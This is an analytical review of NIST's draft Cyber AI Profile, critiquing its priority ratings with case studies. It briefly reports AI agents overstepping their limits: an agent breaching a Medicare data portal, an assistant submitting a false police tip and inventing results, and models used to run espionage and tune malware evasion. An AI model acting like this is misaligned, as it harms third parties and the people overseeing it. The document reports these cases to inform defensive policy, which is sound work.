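The draft takes its example about agents from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, but largely with openly available hacking tools, which defenders already know. It also sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so defenders have little reason to rely on such errors.

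### The case against

ID.RA-01 (rated 1) calls for finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than under previous policies, but it gives no number, which makes the advice hard to follow. A company that cuts its patching time from 30 days to 25 would satisfy it and might still be far too slow.

Familiar defenses can also become less effective. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used multiple agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them. Updating antivirus software more often helps little if attackers have already tested their code against the latest version. A company would do better to monitor what malware does once it runs. The draft recommends this at DE.CM-09 but gives it only a priority of 2 under Thwart.

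Training staff to spot fake voices has a similar weakness, because it works only while the fakes have audible flaws. A rule requiring staff to confirm any unusual payment request by calling a known number would work however good the fake was. The Thwart column has no such rule, even though the draft calls attacks on personnel one of the leading ways attackers get in.

Research could have helped make the advice more specific. The Thwart column's most frequently cited study of AI-enabled attacks is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and asked at which stages AI might cut an attacker's costs the most. Those stages would be natural candidates for a rating of 1, but Megas and colleagues cite the study without saying which finding they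 rely on. They cite it beside the 1 for vulnerability disclosure and also beside a 3 for informing stakeholders about recovery (RC.CO-03), where standard practices apply.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

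The episode supports the priority of 1 for vulnerability disclosure at ID.RA-08. AI helped find serious flaws in software that much of the web depends on, and the leak left the developers less time to deal with them privately. NIST had already begun to prepare for more such discoveries. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked for advice on adapting its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, to AI-powered research.

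It is less clear that attackers' AI made the difference people feared. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Quick patching and restricted access may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people thought.

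Website owners could not rely on faster patching alone, because they could not install a fix before it existed. Until one was available, they could only restrict the site, watch it closely or accept the risk. That choice depends on knowing which servers run PHP (ID.AM-02) and which services the public relies on (GV.OC-04). The draft gives both outcomes a priority of 3 under Thwart.

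## How do the priorities fall across the six functions, and how well founded are they?

In April 2026 NIST proposed dropping the priority ratings, which run from 1 (High) to 3 (Foundational), but they are still the clearest record of what Megas and colleagues thought most urgent. The draft gives no totals, so the figures below come from a new count of all 106 rows and show how many are rated High in each Focus Area.

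| Function | Rows | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |

### Where the High ratings fall

Thwart depends most on Protect, where 9 of the 22 rows are rated High, compared with 15 of 84 across the other five Functions. The nine rows cover ordinary defences such as credentials, permissions, staff training, logs and software maintenance, which fits the view that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more common. Govern has only three High ratings under Thwart, and none concerns suppliers, even though Megas and colleagues note at GV.SC-01 that AI-enabled attacks may target suppliers with access to a company's data.

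Defend has eight Highs in Govern, more than in any other Function, mostly because Govern is the longest table. Defend is rated High in 26% of Govern's rows, the same share as across all six Functions, compared with 36% in Detect. Defend still has more Highs in Govern than Secure or Thwart does. A tool that can block traffic on its own needs a manager who answers for it and a policy on when it may act, and three of the eight Highs deal with this (GV.RR-01, GV.RR-02 and GV.PO-01).

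Secure, which covers protecting AI systems, has the fewest Highs. It also has the most 3s, at 50 rows, compared with 35 under Defend and 38 under Thwart. This is probably because AI changes some security tasks a great deal, such as tracking training data, and hardly affects others, such as locking the server room. Attackers with AI make a wide range of ordinary tasks somewhat more urgent, so Thwart has 44 Moderate ratings and Secure has 33.

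In total, 48 rows have a High rating in at least one Focus Area. A company that took up all three and began with the 1s, as the authors suggest, would therefore start with nearly half the framework. Six rows have a High in every column:

- ID.RA-01: finding and recording vulnerabilities
- ID.RA-03: identifying threats
- ID.RA-04: estimating how likely and how harmful those threats are
- PR.AT-01: training staff
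- PR.PS-04: keeping logs
- RS.AN-03: working out what happened in an incident, and why

These six are mostly about knowing what is going on, so they are a reasonable place to start, but on their own they would do little to prevent a breach.

At the other end, 14 rows have a 3 in every column, including all four on telling people about an incident or the recovery from it (RS.CO-02, RS.CO-03, RC.CO-03 and RC.CO-04).

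### How well the authors support the ratings

The Cyber AI Profile calls its priority ratings subjective, which is hard to avoid in a document this broad. The bigger problem is that readers often can't see the reasoning behind them. The profile promises a rationale for High and Moderate ratings, yet 12 of the 68 such ratings under Thwart have none in their own cell. Four of these cells (GV.OC-02, GV.PO-02, PR.PS-06 and DE.AE-03) contain only a note that standard practices apply. The other eight refer the reader to Defend, which covers a different task. The General Considerations column sometimes fills the gap. At GV.PO-02, for example, it recommends updating AI policies more often, but at GV.OC-02, on stakeholder needs, nothing in it explains why attackers' use of AI makes the outcome more urgent.

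Thwart also has the weakest references. In 42 of its 106 cells, the AI-specific references are still pending, compared with one cell each under Secure and Defend. Five of the 42 are rated High, including RS.AN-03, which covers finding the cause of an incident. Good evidence may be scarce, since the Cyber AI Profile predicts that many AI-enabled attacks will go undetected until defenders understand them better.

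When the draft gives a reason for a priority, it doesn't always explain the number. Under Thwart, PR.AA-01 (managing credentials) and PR.AA-02 (checking that credentials belong to the right person) have the same rationale word for word: AI makes it easier for attackers to gain access. Yet the first has a 1 and the second a 2. At PR.DS-11, the advice on backups is identical under Secure and Defend, but Secure has a 2 and Defend a 3. There may be good reasons for these differences, but the draft has no scoring rule that would show them, and the glossary, which could have defined "critical", is empty.

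The Defend ratings are also ambiguous because they could reflect either the risks of using AI or its benefits. The only High in the Recover table is the Defend rating for RC.RP-02, on choosing and carrying out recovery actions. The cell recommends standard practices and gives no rationale. Its only content about AI is the opportunity to use it to work out which systems to restore first. If that is the reason for the High rating, the rating means that AI would be useful here, not that organizations should address this outcome first.

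NIST published the draft to invite corrections. Its questions to reviewers include "How should the AI-specific considerations inform the prioritization of each Subcategory?", so it had not settled the method. Reviewers can also dispute a proposed number more easily than a blank cell. This justifies publishing the ratings for comment, but it gives a company little reason to rely on them yet.

### Notifying people of incidents: RS.CO-02

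RS.CO-02 reads "Internal and external stakeholders are notified of incidents". Its priority is 3 in all three columns, and the advice under Secure is to follow standard practices. Only Defend has advice specific to AI, recommending a process for notifying staff and suppliers of AI-related incidents and rules on which notices need human review before they go out.

In 2026, some organisations learned only months later that an AI agent had misused their systems. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and the government did not hear about it until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic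 reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

NIST has not linked these cases to the draft, so any lesson for RS.CO-02 is an inference. The cases suggest that a priority of 3 under Secure is too low and that standard practices don't quite fit. A typical notification plan covers people who already deal with the company, such as customers, regulators and suppliers, but an agent with access to the web can cause an incident for someone with no connection to the company. If the broadband company's agent wrongly filed a form on a city council's website, the company might have no contact there, and the council would have no reason to suspect the company.

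The cases are an imperfect test because part of each delay may have passed before the developer knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring might have shortened that part, but better notification would not have. DE.CM-09, which covers such monitoring, already has a priority of 1 under Secure.

NIST would probably reply that, by its own definition, Foundational does not mean low priority. It could add that RS.MA-01, rated 2 under Secure, already includes a warning that a leak of personal data may trigger notification laws. That is a fair defence of the rating, but it does not address the missing advice about strangers. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a paper for a working session in April, also acknowledges that low ratings could make it harder for an organisation to justify spending on an outcome it considers critical.

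### Protecting data in transit: PR.DS-02

PR.DS-02 covers data in transit, for example when a customer's browser sends a password to the broadband company. Companies protect such data mainly by encrypting it. This row also has a 3 in every column, and standard practices apply in all of them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the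 discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum standards.

The link to PR.DS-02 is again an inference. The remedy is to replace the old algorithms, just as it would be if human mathematicians had found the weaknesses, but it is now more urgent. Megas and colleagues gave vulnerability disclosure (ID.RA-08) a 1 under Thwart because AI makes a familiar task more urgent, and the same reasoning would now support at least a 2 for PR.DS-02. The urgency is greatest for data that must stay secret for years, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a method becomes known.

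NIST could not reasonably have been expected to predict this a year in advance, but the rating was hard to explain even in December 2025. The General Considerations for data in transit list the same dangers as those for stored data (PR.DS-01), including poisoning and leaks. Yet stored data is rated 1 under both Secure and Defend, and 2 under Thwart.

NIST could again point to its definition of Foundational. It could also argue that AI doesn't change how encryption is done, since its April essay cites encrypting a model's weights as a task that AI leaves unchanged. That argument justifies the advice to follow standard practices, but not the ratings, which are supposed to measure urgency.

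### NIST's proposal to drop the ratings

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many people found the ratings unclear. According to the NIST essay, they asked for better names and definitions, an additional level, an account of the method, and an explanation of what it means when one outcome has different ratings in different Focus Areas. NIST set out four options:

- keep the three levels, define them better and apply the same rubric to every row;
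- add a fourth level for outcomes that should come before all others;
- replace the ratings with a scale of how much AI changes each outcome (minimal, significant or substantial);
- drop the ratings, and keep the notes and references.

NIST prefers the last option. Priorities differ between hospitals, shops and power companies, and the profile is for all of them. An organisation may also be using a Community Profile for its own industry whose ratings conflict with these. And AI changes so fast that any ratings could soon be out of date, a concern that the December announcement about cryptography supports. NIST adds that ratings are an optional part of a Community Profile, and that its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning, navigation and timing services have none.

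These are good reasons, but the change would remove the feature that most helps an organisation with little money. A security manager would have notes on 106 outcomes but no suggestion of where to begin. NIST expects the notes to help organisations set their own priorities, which is easier for a bank with a risk department than for a small broadband company.

Rating how much AI changes each outcome looks like a better compromise. Readers could check the ratings against the text of each row, and they would not conflict with an industry profile's ratings, which measure something else. They would also have stayed accurate for longer. For example, PR.DS-02 would have had the lowest rating in 2025 and could reasonably keep it now, because companies still protect data in transit the same way.

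NIST may also replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Some commenters found it ambiguous, and some objected that language models face threats that standard controls don't cover, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights. NIST would prefer "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which is more accurate because it states what NIST found without implying that everyone agrees on what standard practice is. But under the proposed definition, the new phrase still means that an organisation's existing programme is sufficient. NIST did not choose a version with a reminder to cover an AI system's integrations and the channels through which it acts, which would have been more useful for agents.

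### The workshop, the comments and the working sessions

NIST has summarised the comments without naming the people who sent them, but two groups have made their position public. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, both initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, support the profile in the Center's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*. They argue that the subject is timely and that guidance should build on the Cybersecurity Framework, which organisations already widely use. NIST likewise reports hearing throughout the project that people did not want an entirely new system for AI.

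The agenda for the January workshop, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop #2* (2026), includes a panel on related NIST projects, such as work on identities for AI agents. NIST's report on the workshop lists governance, AI attack surfaces and the profile's stability over time among the main themes. Participants also asked for help with both managing risk across an organisation and putting specific measures in place.

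Three online working sessions followed in the spring. The 28 April session covered the ratings and the phrase about standard practices. The 5 May session covered AI agents and zero trust, a security approach in which no user or device is trusted by default. The 12 May session covered how to make the profile easier to use.

For that last session, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) takes up a problem similar to the broadband company's. Commenters wanted the profile to distinguish the duties of AI developers, deployers and users. NIST prefers to add a representative list of roles from its AI Risk Management Framework. It is wary of assigning a role to every row because companies divide the work differently. Marking the steps that only a developer can take would avoid most of that difficulty.

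Commenters also wanted more on supply chains, and NIST favours giving them their own section. They disagreed about the AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other parts in an AI system. Some thought it necessary for audits, while others thought the standards and tools too immature. NIST would treat it as a supplement to the existing software bill of materials and publish a minimum list of contents. The 14 suggested items include the sources of the training data and the system prompt (a model's standing instructions). They also include evidence, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, that would let an auditor confirm which model is running. That evidence could help a buyer whose vendor changes the model without warning, if the vendor agreed to provide it. NIST acknowledges that the work might distract from the profile's main purpose.

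The final version will come with an Excel workbook for filtering and sorting the tables. One mock-up shows how to sort the rows by priority, which will be useful only if NIST keeps the priorities.

### The current status and the new name

NIST has not said when the next version, the initial public draft, will appear. In mid-November 2026, the NIST project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's page mistakenly calls the December 2025 document the "initial public draft".

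The project page now uses the name Cyber SI Profile, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The page doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is the White House executive order of September 2026 on that term, which also led NIST to rename COSAiS. The profile's subject appears to be the same, since the page refers to "Generative SI", for instance, and still lists the draft under its old title. The project also covers software for forecasting a restaurant's orders, so the new name could easily mislead readers who take "super intelligence" in its usual sense of AI far beyond human ability.

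### Legal weight

The draft has no legal force of its own, and neither the project page nor the discussion essays mention a regulator or contract that relies on it. A note at the front lets federal agencies use the draft's concepts before NIST finishes related publications, but existing requirements stay in force until then. Crowell & Moring's suggestion that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark is therefore still a prediction. Ferraro's alert for the firm, *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity Solicits Public Comment*, begins by stressing how early a draft this is.

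Companies should be especially careful about writing the ratings into contracts, because the next version of the profile might not contain them. If the broadband company required its AI vendor to achieve every outcome rated 1 under Secure, that clause could stop making sense. A clause that named the outcomes themselves, such as PR.AA-05 on permissions, would still make sense, because the outcomes come from CSF 2.0.
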